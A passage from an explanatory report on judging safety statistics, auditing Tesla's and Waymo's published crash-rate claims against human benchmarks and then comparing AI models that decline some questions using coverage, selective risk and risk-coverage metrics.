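The Austin result in the IIHS study is based on too few crashes for a reliable comparison. Waymo had 2 crashes there in 555,000 miles, a rate 4% above the human one. In *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, Lewinsky presented Austin as an exception to the otherwise favourable results.

Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance, almost exactly the same number as Waymo. One crash fewer would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the fleet could be far safer than human drivers or nearly four times as dangerous.

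Even with no crashes in 555,000 miles, Waymo could not have shown that it was safer than human drivers in Austin. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its crash rate would have been 5.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 3.48. It would have needed about 860,000 miles without a crash to lower that bound to the human rate. The 84% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo now reports for Austin is far more reliable because it is based on 21 million miles.

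### Finer strata and noisier rates

Reweighting a record by road, hour or weather removes bias, but it also divides the crashes among more strata, which makes each rate less certain. For example, if a fleet's unadjusted crash rate is 20% too high because the fleet drives on harder streets, reweighting might remove that bias but make the random error one and a half times as large.

With 100 crashes, the random error in the unadjusted rate is about 10%. Including the 20% bias brings the typical error to √(0.20² + 0.10²), or 22%, compared with 15% for the reweighted rate. With only 16 crashes, the unadjusted rate has an error of 32% and the reweighted rate 37.5%, so the adjustment makes the estimate worse. The two errors are equal at about 31 crashes. More driving reduces the random error but not the bias, so finer strata can become worthwhile as a fleet grows. Indirect standardisation largely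 avoids the extra noise from reweighting.

When Teoh and colleagues broke crashes down by type, some types had very few crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Its rate of crashes with pedestrians was 76% lower, based on one crash, and that result was also compatible with no difference. In Waymo's much larger record through June 2026, its cars had 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected for human drivers.

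### Minor crashes as a guide to fatal ones

Deaths are so rare that minor crashes provide much more data for judging a fleet. But a fall in minor crashes implies the same proportional fall in fatal ones only if the system changes every kind of crash equally, because the two groups contain different mixes of crashes. Front-to-rear collisions make up a smaller share of fatal crashes than of minor ones, and crashes with pedestrians make up a larger share.

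Suppose that, among human drivers, front-to-rear collisions are 50% of all crashes and 15% of fatal ones, while pedestrian crashes are 1% of all crashes and 15% of fatal ones. A system that halves front-to-rear collisions, triples pedestrian crashes and changes nothing else would have 23% fewer crashes than human drivers but about 22% more fatal crashes.

Minor crashes can also understate the benefit for more serious ones. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate was 63% below the human rate for crashes without injuries and 81% below it for crashes with injuries. Waymo points out that speeding, drunk driving, distraction and unbelted passengers are leading causes of fatal crashes, and that it designed its service to reduce or eliminate them. This makes a large reduction in deaths plausible, but the study could not test it. Waymo had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but human drivers would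 have had only about 1.1, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of having none.

New technology can also kill in ways that don't appear in earlier crash statistics. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017, but that 320 people had died from airbag deployments by the start of 2009. Nobody could have predicted those deaths by counting minor crashes in cars without airbags.

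Serious injuries are a better guide to deaths than dented bumpers are, because the crashes that cause them have more in common with fatal ones. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, so that a system cannot appear safer by turning serious injuries into deaths. But among human drivers, probably only about a tenth of the crashes in that category are fatal. Waymo's 95% reduction in the category is encouraging, but it does not establish a 95% reduction in deaths.

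### Choices that can create a result

A company can also get a significant result from an ordinary record by choosing when and how to test it. The simplest way is to keep testing and stop when the result looks good. If a fleet is exactly as safe as people, a single test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced tests of the growing record, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 14%, and with twenty it reaches 25%. Dividing a record into many strata and testing each one has a similar effect. If an analyst tests 20 independent strata with no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

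Scanlon and colleagues call this a paradox of large datasets, because more data allow more analyses, which create more chances to find and publish a flattering result. They add that false results should fade as mileage grows, provided someone keeps repeating the analysis.

The choice of dates can have the same effect. Suppose a fleet drives 1 million miles a quarter and has 6, 5, 1, 2, 6 and 4 crashes in six quarters. Its average is 4 per million miles, the same as the human rate. If the company reports only the third and fourth quarters, the reported rate is 1.5, or 62% below the human rate. A one-sided test of those two quarters gives a p-value of 0.04.

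There are legitimate reasons for choosing different periods, and Scanlon and colleagues describe five options.

| Reporting window | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One software version | Judging that version | May never cover enough miles |
| Successive blocks of equal mileage | Showing a trend | A block can mix versions |
| A rolling window of recent miles | Judging recent performance | Also mixes versions |
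| A custom period | Matching the dates of the human data | Human crash data can be more than a year late |
| All miles to date | Making the most of a small record | Slow to reflect changes |

Pooling software versions increases statistical power but can hide a recent decline in safety. Suppose a fleet drives 90 million miles at 1 crash per million miles, then 10 million miles at 3 per million after a bad update. Its overall rate is 1.2 per million, which is 40% below a human rate of 2, even though the version now on the road crashes 50% more often than humans do. Pooling can also hide an improvement if a company has fixed a serious fault but its average still includes the old crashes.

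Waymo pools all its driverless miles. It defends this partly by arguing that most of the miles are recent, and more than four-fifths of them are from after 2024. It also notes that researchers often pool several manufacturers' systems when they study a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating a technology's overall effect, but a passenger needs to know about the current version.

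Waymo may now have enough miles to study some versions separately, since it was driving more than 4 million miles a week by its 170-million-mile update. At that rate, a version used across the fleet for eight weeks would cover about 32 million miles. It would have about 21 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate, compared with about 120 for human drivers over the same distance. That gap would easily be enough to show that the version was safer than human drivers. But if the next version were 20% worse and had 26 crashes over the same distance, chance could easily explain the difference between the two versions.

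Outsiders often don't know which software version a car was running. Jäger and colleagues found no version numbers in California's disengagement data, so they had to assume that a group of Waymo cars that entered service at around the same time ran the same software.

### Fixing the plan in advance

The main remedy is to make these choices before seeing the results. Scanlon and colleagues recommend that companies and researchers publish their human benchmarks before a fleet has driven far, ideally before it has driven at all. The plan should state the questions, data sources, types of crash and adjustments for driving conditions, and include a power analysis that estimates when the fleet will have enough miles for a useful test. Critics can then object to a benchmark before anyone knows whether it will favour the company.

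An analyst should also fix the reporting window before the analysis and choose it to suit the question. Scanlon and colleagues suggest publishing results for several windows side by side. The analyst can still test regularly if the plan allows for it. For example, an analyst who schedules five evenly spaced tests can keep the overall chance of a false positive at about 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.016 each time.

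Waymo has published benchmarks for fatal crashes and says it will test its record against them once a power analysis indicates that a significant result is possible. Setting the benchmarks in advance is better than choosing them afterwards, but the company still decides when to publish. An outside researcher could instead announce a test date and run the comparison on Waymo's public data.

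## Auditing published safety claims: Tesla and Waymo

Every published safety claim rests on the company's choice of crash definition, benchmark and dates. To audit the claim, a reader has to identify those choices. Tesla and Waymo both publish enough about their methods for an outsider to do much of this.

### The RAVE checklist

In January 2024, traffic safety researchers from universities, insurers and industry met for two days in Washington to agree on how to judge the crash records of automated cars. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, turned the discussion into fifteen recommendations. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, and the recommendations fall into three groups:

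- Quality and validity: match the crash and exposure data, lean towards understating the system's safety where bias remains, prefer outcomes that someone can measure directly, transform the data only where that helps, and quantify uncertainty.
- Transparency: cite every data source, describe both sets of data and the deployment, record each step well enough for someone else to repeat it, and state the limitations.
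- Interpretation: build on earlier research, ask a specific question, draw only conclusions that the design supports, be careful about applying results from minor crashes to severe ones, and give rates as incidents per unit of exposure.

Seven of the checklist's fifteen authors worked for companies whose records it is meant to judge: four at Waymo, two at Cruise and one at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. Two more worked at IIHS. However, most of the checklist's advice is standard in epidemiology.

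The checklist covers Level 4 systems. According to the checklist, a person in the driver's seat creates further problems, such as frequent switching between automated and manual driving. Tesla's supervised software is therefore outside the checklist's scope, but the same questions about events, exposure and benchmarks apply to it.

### How Tesla counts collisions

Tesla takes its collision definitions from a federal rule on vehicle data recorders. A *major collision* sets off an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once. A *minor collision* sets off none of these but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts both regardless of fault.

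These definitions are a strength of the report. Scanlon and colleagues suggest using airbag deployments and changes in speed because these measures don't depend on whether a driver calls the police. But they miss some serious harm, since a car can kill a pedestrian without slowing abruptly or setting off an airbag. Tesla acknowledges that some fatal crashes involve no airbag deployment.

Tesla attributes a collision to its driving software if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. In November 2025, the company reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion North American miles, or one every 5.1 million miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). It put the US average at one every 698,781 miles. The ratio of these distances is 7.3, which is evidently the source of the advertised "7x", even though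 Tesla's product page presents it as a comparison with Teslas driven without the software.

### How Tesla built the US average

To get the national figure, Tesla divided the miles that all American vehicles drove by the number of vehicles in the federal sample of towing crashes mentioned earlier. A car that needed a tow but whose airbags never deployed can therefore count as a major collision in the national figure but not in Tesla's own. Tesla describes the national count as covering every vehicle in those crashes, which would include a car that drove away after the other one needed a tow.

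Tesla also wanted separate national figures for highways and other roads, but the federal sources have no breakdown that matches its own. It borrowed the pattern from its manually driven cars. If those cars have t major collisions per mile overall and tₕ on highways, and the national rate is U, then Tesla's estimate of the national highway rate is

Uₕ = U × tₕ ÷ t

Tesla estimated the rate on other roads in the same way. For minor collisions, it multiplied the national rate of major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions in its manually driven fleet. By the European dossier's counts, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 3.05 minor collisions for every major one. Dividing 698,781 miles by 3.05 gives about 229,000 miles, the minor-collision benchmark that Gioino applied to Tesla's robotaxis.

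The national highway and minor-collision figures are scaled up from Tesla owners' patterns, so they contain no separate evidence about how other Americans drive on highways or how often they have minor collisions. Tesla argues that its manually driven fleet is a reasonable stand-in because it includes more than 3 million American cars, has cars in every state and covers over 30 billion miles a year, but a fleet's size does not make it typical.

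### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars the "most direct and statistically valid" one, because both groups are in the same fleet and report collisions through the same equipment. It says the comparison with the US average only reinforces the result. This is a good argument, and similar comparisons have been used before. The RAVE checklist cites a 2017 study by Cicchino that compared cars with and without crash-prevention features, and found that a collision warning combined with automatic braking halved the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front. But automatic braking is normally on all the time, whereas Tesla's drivers turn its software on for some miles and not others.

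Tesla's dossier for European regulators contains enough data to compare the possible benchmarks. The figures below cover North America from January to October 2025, for software running on Tesla's Hardware 4 computer. The US average is the one Tesla published in November 2025.

| Comparison group | Major collisions per million miles in that group | With the software | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
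| US average | 1.43 | 0.20 | 86% |
| Older Teslas without active safety features | 1.18 | 0.20 | 83% |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 0.51 | 0.20 | 61% |
| The same Teslas, with both groups on the same mix of roads | 0.51 | 0.26 | 48% |

The last row uses direct standardisation. Drivers did 63% of their miles with the software on highways, compared with 46% of their manual miles in cars with active safety features. Tesla gives collisions and miles for highways, arterial roads, urban collectors (busier local streets) and local access roads. Applying the manual mix to the software's rates on those four road types gives

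0.457 × 0.118 + 0.100 × 0.144 + 0.330 × 0.383 + 0.113 × 0.597 = 0.26

The advantage therefore shrinks from a factor of seven to about two. Chance explains little of the remaining 48% reduction, since its 95% confidence interval is roughly 42% to 54%.

Differences in when and where people use the software could explain much more. In the earlier freeway example, a system with no effect appeared to halve crashes because drivers used it at easy moments. Tesla's remaining advantage is about the same size, so the published data cannot rule out that its software has no effect, though the example doesn't show that this is the case. Tesla describes the results as "observational associations". The manual group also appears to include cars older than those with Hardware 4, so differences between the cars may explain part of the gap.

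The five-second window probably matters less. A 30-second window would erase the 48% reduction only if drivers had switched off the software between 5 and 30 seconds before roughly 360 major collisions, nearly as many as the 382 already attributed to the software. This assumes that the added collisions fell on the same mix of roads. So many seems unlikely, but Tesla could settle the question by publishing the 30-second count.

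### Koopman's objections

Koopman argued in November 2025 that "we can conclude nothing useful" from Tesla's report about the software's practical safety. Many of his objections concern the national average. The average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks safety features that new cars have, so almost any new car would compare well with it. By Tesla's figures, cars using the software drove 8.9 million highway miles per major collision, while manually driven Teslas with active safety features drove about 5 million. Koopman points out that this is a 1.8-fold advantage for the software, compared with 5.9-fold over the national figure.

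He also found that Tesla's baselines contradict each other. Tesla treats its oldest cars as similar to the average American car, but off the highway they had one major collision every 776,000 miles, compared with one every 505,000 miles in the national estimate. These cars may have had better drivers or easier roads, or Tesla may have missed some of their crashes. Any of these would make them a poor substitute for the average car.

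Some crashes destroy the equipment that would have reported them. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. These missing reports make Tesla's cars look safer when compared with national records, which don't depend on data sent by the car. They bias the comparison between two groups of Teslas only if they are more common in one group. Tesla also publishes no separate death rate, although it has to report deaths to NHTSA when it learns of them.

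Koopman's criticism of the highway figures is weaker. At the time, Tesla had not clearly defined a highway. By Tesla's baselines, crashes were 2.97 times as frequent on other roads as on highways. Koopman compared this with a federal finding that death rates are 1.92 times as high in rural driving as in urban driving, and described the two as differing by a factor of 5.7. But the federal figure compares deaths on rural and urban roads, while Tesla's compares airbag deployments on highways and other roads. Waymo's researchers found injury crashes 1.7 to 2.8 times as frequent on surface streets as on freeways, so Tesla's ratio is only slightly above that range.

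Tesla's later dossier answers some of these points. It defines highways as limited-access roads that usually exclude pedestrians and cyclists, and divides the other roads into three classes. Tesla also says it spent several months checking the collision data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, including whether the software was on and whether any collisions appeared twice. That is more outside scrutiny than Koopman could find in 2025, but other researchers still cannot repeat the checks.

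### Reuters and the senators

Reuters published an investigation of Tesla's claims on May 28, 2026. Senators Markey and Blumenthal summarised it in a June letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Most of the criticisms match Koopman's. The letter does not independently confirm his point about missing crash transmissions, because the senators cite him for it.

The investigation also found that federal data have a separate category for airbag deployments, which Tesla could have used instead of crashes that required towing. If, for example, only half of the vehicles in Tesla's national count had an airbag deployment, the factor of 7.3 would fall to about 3.7. Tesla says the towing sample was the closest match among the three federal databases it considered. One of the others mostly covers crashes that only damaged property, and the third covers only deaths.

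The senators also object to how Tesla's leaders have used the figures. The chief financial officer reportedly said that a car using the software was "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk showed a chart that read "85% less crashes". Musk's figure roughly matches the first row of the table above, the least suitable comparison for an owner deciding whether to turn the software on.

Former Tesla workers who labelled driving videos told Reuters that they had seen cars hit a concrete wall, fail to avoid a construction zone and nearly strike children. Their accounts show that the software can fail badly, but not how often, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many uneventful miles the cars drove between those incidents. The senators asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims, and urged it to make companies disclose the data and methods behind any safety claim they publish.

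### Why Tesla's factor keeps growing

In February 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven with the software, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). Tesla now put the US average at one every 660,000 miles. The ratio between the two figures had risen from 7.3 to 8.0, but only about two-fifths of the increase came from the software's record, and the rest came from the lower figure for the US average.

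By the summer, Tesla was reporting 5.5 million miles per major collision with the software and 2.2 million for manual driving with active safety features. The software figure was 8.3 times the February national figure. It was 2.5 times the figure for manual Teslas, little changed from 2.4 times in February. Carscoops objected that the headline comparison ignored how much of the software's driving is on highways. By November, Tesla was claiming "9x fewer" major collisions than human drivers, according to Motorhead.

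### The effect of a changing mix of roads

As owners use the software more in cities, its overall crash rate should rise even if it drives no worse on any road. According to Motorhead, roads other than highways made up 36% of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report. Tesla's national baselines of 1.5 million miles per major collision on highways and 505,000 elsewhere correspond to rates of 0.667 and 1.980 per million miles. With those rates held constant,

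R(36%) = 0.64 × 0.667 + 0.36 × 1.980 = 1.140

R(42%) = 0.58 × 0.667 + 0.42 × 1.980 = 1.218

The overall rate rises by about 7%. The software's own rates from the European dossier give almost the same result, because its crashes are also nearly three times as frequent off the highway as on it.

Tesla's own data support the first share. In the dossier, non-highway roads made up 31.7% of the software's North American miles in the first ten months of 2024, 36.9% in the same months of 2025, and 38.4% in October 2025 alone. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) reports over 3 billion city miles out of 8.2 billion, or about 37%. The 42% figure fits the trend, but Motorhead is its only source.

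Motorhead argues that the software has become less safe, citing federal crash reports and a decline in Tesla's own figures for miles per collision. The change in roads alone could explain a fall of up to about 6% in miles per collision. It could also mean that the rise from 5.1 to 5.5 million miles per collision between November and July understates the improvement on each type of road.

The federal reports are harder to interpret. By Motorhead's count, airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance rose by 186% off the highway and 160% on highways between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Non-highway crashes therefore grew by about 10% relative to highway crashes. If the non-highway share of miles did rise from 36% to 42%, non-highway miles grew by about 29% relative to highway miles. The non-highway crash rate per mile would then have fallen relative to the highway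 rate, which suggests that city driving did not become less safe relative to highway driving as its share grew. However, the crash counts may include Tesla's older Autopilot, and the periods for crashes and miles don't match exactly.

The RAVE checklist favors crashes per mile over miles per crash, which makes averaging mistakes easier to avoid. Someone who drives equally far on highways and other roads might average Tesla's two miles-per-crash baselines and expect a major collision every million miles. The correct figure is about 756,000 miles, because the crash rates have to be averaged before converting the result back into a distance.

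### Tesla's European evidence

Before FSD (Supervised) was approved in Europe, Tesla's engineers tested it over 793,000 miles in eight countries. Tesla reports no major or minor collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". This is a more lenient standard than the one used for the North American figures, which count collisions regardless of blame. The distance is also short enough that manually driven Teslas, at their North American collision rate, would average only about 1.6 collisions and have a one-in-five chance of having none.

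Automatic emergency braking, which a car activates when it detects an imminent collision, provides a more informative result. On North American local access roads, cars using the software had 84% fewer activations per mile than manually driven ones. On Europe's local access roads, they had about 4% more, but that estimate comes from only 37 activations, and Tesla notes that the tests combined several software versions. Tesla had also trained the European drivers to intervene as little as possible, so part of the North American reduction may come from customers taking over. Unfamiliar European streets could also explain the difference.

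In July 2026, Tesla claimed that owners using its driving software in five European Union countries had 5.2 times fewer collisions than in manual driving, zecar reported. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) gives the breakdown by road type. Cars using the software had no major collisions in 41.9 million kilometres on highways, and 6 collisions in 23.8 million kilometres on other roads. Tesla claimed 8.5 times fewer collisions than in manual driving on highways and 2.8 times fewer on other roads.

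Tesla could not have calculated a highway factor from zero collisions with the software, but its numbers are consistent if it treated that count as one. Manual drivers would then have had 8.5 collisions on highways and 6 × 2.8, or about 17, on other roads. That makes roughly 25 expected collisions on the same mix of roads, against 6 with the software, a factor of 4.2 instead of 5.2. With only 6 collisions, the 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 11.5. The result still favours driving with the software, but it is much less precise than "5.2 times" suggests.

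### Auditing Waymo's Safety Impact Hub

Waymo publishes its safety figures on a web page called the Safety Impact Hub. In September 2026 it updated the page to cover the 271.3 million driverless miles its cars had driven by the end of June. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) notes that this was the first time Waymo had expressed its results as crashes avoided.

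The figure comes from the published rates. Human drivers would have had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1,023 over that distance, while Waymo had 0.67, or about 182, a difference of 841. Some headlines, including Loupia's, reported these crashes as 841 injuries, but a single crash can injure several people.

The estimate of 841 prevented injury crashes also depends on what would have happened without Waymo. It is based on human drivers covering all 271 million miles, including those a robotaxi drives empty on its way to a passenger. That is reasonable if passengers would otherwise have taken a human-driven taxi, but if they would have driven their own cars, they would not have driven the empty miles. If, for illustration, 40% of the miles were empty, people would have driven 163 million miles and had about 614 injury crashes, so Waymo would have prevented 432. Its cars would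 still have had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

Waymo matches its benchmark to its own driving more closely than Tesla does. It adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive but not for weather, and its researchers have tested the effect of time of day and day of the week in a separate study. The benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison must also leave out any freeway miles Waymo's cars drive. If a tenth of the counted miles were on freeways where people had half as many injury crashes per mile as on the benchmark's roads, the benchmark would be about 5% too high.

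The objection about old cars also applies to Waymo, because its fleet is fairly new and its benchmark is the average driver, whose car may be old. Tesla's data allow a harsh test of how much this could matter. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 57% fewer major collisions per mile than older Teslas without them. That gap also reflects differences in drivers and roads, and it is measured in airbag deployments, not injuries. But even if Waymo's whole human benchmark fell by 57%, to 1.62 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate would still be 59% below that.

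Waymo's claim about severe crashes is less certain than its claim about injuries. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) repeats the severe-crash claim, which is based on 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Because a count this small can vary by chance, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

Waymo publishes its mileage and the human data by map cell, so outsiders can recalculate the benchmark. They can also check Waymo's crashes against the federal reports. Waymo therefore meets much of the checklist's standard for transparency, while Tesla's report does not. Waymo's reporting still has two weaknesses, since outsiders have to trust its mileage and the company combines results from all its software versions.

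Waymo's employees wrote most of the research behind the hub, so outside replication is important. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) called the IIHS study independent. IIHS made its own judgements about which crashes to count and found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as the hub's 82%. The study's independence was limited because it used Waymo's mileage and two of its three researchers, Teoh and Kidd, had written the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff. Even so, nobody outside Tesla has been able to do a comparable study of its supervised software's record.

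### Waymo against Tesla

Both companies count airbag crashes, but comparing their rates directly may be misleading. Waymo's analysis of 71.1 million miles included 34 such crashes, or 0.48 per million miles. Tesla's supervised software had 240 in 706 million non-highway miles, or 0.34 per million, which is 29% lower.

Comparing each system with human drivers reverses the ranking. Koopman cites Waymo's report of 79% fewer airbag crashes than its human benchmark. Tesla's non-highway crash rate was 55% below that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

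Neither calculation shows which system drives better. Waymo's rate and percentage imply that human drivers would have about 2.3 airbag crashes per million miles where its cars drive, roughly three times the rate of manually driven Teslas off the highway. Waymo's streets are probably harder to drive, and its benchmark includes older cars. The companies may also differ on whether to count a crash when only the other vehicle's airbags deploy. Tesla's figure also measures the system together with a driver ready to intervene.

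The evidence supports a separate conclusion about each company. Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had on the same streets, and no known flaw in the comparison could explain a gap that large. Tesla drivers who use the supervised software have about half as many airbag crashes per mile as those driving Teslas by hand on the same types of road, but it is unknown how much of that difference is due to the software. These conclusions don't show which company's software is better.

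Better data could make these claims easier to compare. Tesla could release collisions and miles by place, hour and weather for the same cars with the software on and off, along with the number of takeovers. That would show how much of the 48% reduction remains when driving conditions are matched more closely. Waymo could publish its results by software version and weather. For a direct comparison, the most useful data would come from Austin, where both companies run driverless cars. Each would need to release its driverless miles and crashes for the same map cells and hours, using the same definition of an injury crash.

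Even then, collecting enough data to compare them would take months. Waymo has driven 21 million miles in Austin, with about 11 injury crashes. At its mid-October pace of 438,000 miles a week, Tesla would need about 48 weeks to drive as far. If it had 22 injury crashes over that distance, twice as many as Waymo, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.08, so the difference would not be statistically significant. With 33 injury crashes, the p-value would be about 0.001.

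## Comparing models that decline some questions

A robotaxi company decides in advance where its cars may drive, but an AI model that can decline questions sets its domain one question at a time. Two models that take the same test may therefore answer different parts of it. But the tester has a complete list of the questions each model declined, which is an advantage over a traffic researcher.

### Coverage and selective risk

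Suppose a test has N questions. Let aᵢ be 1 if the model answers question i and 0 if it declines, and let eᵢ be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

coverage = Σ aᵢ ÷ N

selective risk = Σ aᵢeᵢ ÷ Σ aᵢ

Selective risk is a model's error rate on the questions it answers. In the following example, two models take a test of 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 500 | 1,000 |
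| Wrong answers | 10 | 60 |
| Coverage | 50% | 100% |
| Selective risk | 2% | 6% |
| Wrong answers on the 500 questions A answered | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong answers on the other 500 | declined | 55 |

A's headline error rate is a third of B's, but B made half as many errors as A on the questions both answered. B's headline rate is higher only because it also attempted the 500 questions A declined and got 11% of them wrong. The comparison on shared questions is slightly biased in A's favour, because it includes only questions A chose to answer, presumably those it was most likely to get right.

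Ten errors by model A against five by model B is weak evidence of a difference in accuracy. Only the questions that exactly one model got wrong help show which model is more accurate. If the two sets of errors don't overlap, there are 15 such questions, and a split of 10 to 5 has a two-sided p-value of 0.30. Even if A also got wrong all five questions that B did, the split would be 5 to 0 and the p-value would be 0.06.

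### The risk-coverage curve

Most models that decline questions do so when a confidence score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the model decline more often, which usually lowers its selective risk. A tester who has the scores can therefore work out how B would have performed if it had declined as often as A.

To draw the *risk-coverage curve*, the tester has the model answer every question and sorts the answers from most to least confident. The tester accepts the answers one at a time in that order and, after each, plots the error rate among accepted answers against the share of questions accepted. Suppose B's 60 errors are distributed as follows.

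| Answers accepted, most confident first | Errors so far | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 600 | 10 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 800 | 25 | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The shape of the curve depends on how accurate the model is and on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If B's confidence were higher for every right answer than for any wrong one, B could answer 940 questions without an error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this perfect ordering as an upper limit and measures how far real models fall short of it. It finds that the usual ways of correcting overconfident scores do little to close the gap, because they rescale the scores without changing their order. If a model reports 99% confidence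 in answers that are right 90% of the time, lowering all its scores to better match its accuracy doesn't change which answers it accepts first. Rescaling does change how many answers clear a fixed threshold, so it can change a model's reported error rate without making the model better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Equal coverage or equal error

With B's curve, the tester can compare the two models' errors at the same coverage. If B's errors are spread evenly between its 400th and 600th answers, it makes 7 errors in its 500 most confident answers, for a selective risk of 1.4%, compared with 2% for A. The tester can also compare coverage at the same selective risk. B can answer about 636 questions before its selective risk reaches 2%, whereas A answers 500.

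Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, define two formal problems for models that can decline cases. A hospital with enough staff to review 20% of its scans would fix coverage at 80% and look for the lowest error rate. A hospital that can tolerate a 1% error rate would fix that rate and look for the highest coverage.

Two models with equal coverage may answer different questions. B made 7 errors in its 500 most confident answers but only 5 on A's 500 questions, so the two sets can't be identical. Comparing the models at equal coverage is fair when they are candidates for the same job, since choosing what to answer is part of the job. It is less useful for finding out which model is more accurate on a particular subject.

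The ranking of two models can also change with coverage, as the ranking of two fleets can change with the mix of roads. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods for building models that abstain, using 44 image and tabular data sets. No method was best overall, most differences were not statistically significant, and the best choice depended on what the user wanted. They also checked whether each method kept to its target coverage and whether it declined one class of cases more than another, neither of which selective risk measures.

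### The area under the curve

Researchers who want a single number often average the selective risk over all levels of coverage, which gives the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC). A lower area is better. Errors in very confident answers add the most to the AURC, because they raise the selective risk at almost every level of coverage, and raise it most when few answers have been accepted.

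Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out the weight that each error receives. If G is the share of questions on which the model is no more confident than on this one, the weight is

−ln(1 − G)

An error at the boundary of the most confident 1% has a weight of 4.6, almost seven times the weight of 0.69 for an error in the middle of the ranking.

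Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this is far too much. Selective risk tells a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong, but in their view it is the wrong quantity to average when judging the whole system. They replace it with *generalised risk*, which divides the accepted errors by all the questions instead of by the accepted ones:

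generalised risk = Σ aᵢeᵢ ÷ N

The last column of B's table shows the generalised risk. Its average over all levels of coverage is the *area under the generalised risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC), which can be read as the average chance that a question leads to an undetected error. The AUGRC runs from 0 to ½, because a model that gets everything wrong has a generalised risk equal to its coverage, and coverage averages ½. Each error now has a weight of G, so an error at the top of the ranking counts only twice as much as one in the middle.

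AURC and AUGRC can rank the same models differently. Suppose model C makes one error in 100 answers, on the question where it is most confident. Model D makes five errors in 100, on the answers it ranks 46th to 50th by confidence. C's AURC is 0.052 and D's is 0.037, so D looks better despite making five times as many errors. C is better on AUGRC, with 0.010 against D's 0.027. Traub and colleagues tested 13 ways of scoring confidence on six data sets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of them.

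Whichever area is used, the choice of model still depends on how it will be used. Someone who will accept only the 40 most confident answers should choose D, which has no errors among them. Both areas also combine accuracy with the ability to recognise errors. Rabanser and Papernot note that the area under the equivalent accuracy curve favours models that are accurate when they answer everything, so a model that is poor at recognising its errors can still score well by making few of them.

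### A stated cost for errors and refusals

If the user can say how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal, no curve is necessary. Let w be the cost of a wrong answer and r the cost of a refusal. Then

cost of A = 10w + 500r

cost of B = 60w

A is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer, w, is more than ten times the penalty for a refusal, r. B is the obvious choice for a trivia game, but A might be for drug doses. A model with an accurate estimate of its chance of error, p, should answer whenever pw is less than r. If w is ten times r, it should answer when its chance of being right is above 90%.

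The user can also combine the models by letting A decide which questions to accept and B answer them. This would cost 5w + 500r, which is less than A's cost for any w and r.

The harm from a refusal depends on what happens next, just as the harm from a refused taxi trip depends on who drives instead. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), for example, assigns no penalty to refusals by models that check scientific claims, and treats wrongly supporting a claim as worse than wrongly rejecting one. But if refusals carry no penalty, a model can get the best score by refusing everything, so a test of this kind must also require models to answer a minimum share of questions. Across the six language models tested, accuracy varied only modestly, while declining low-confidence claims cut the error rate substantially. For work like this, the confidence level below which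 a model declines may matter more than which model is used.

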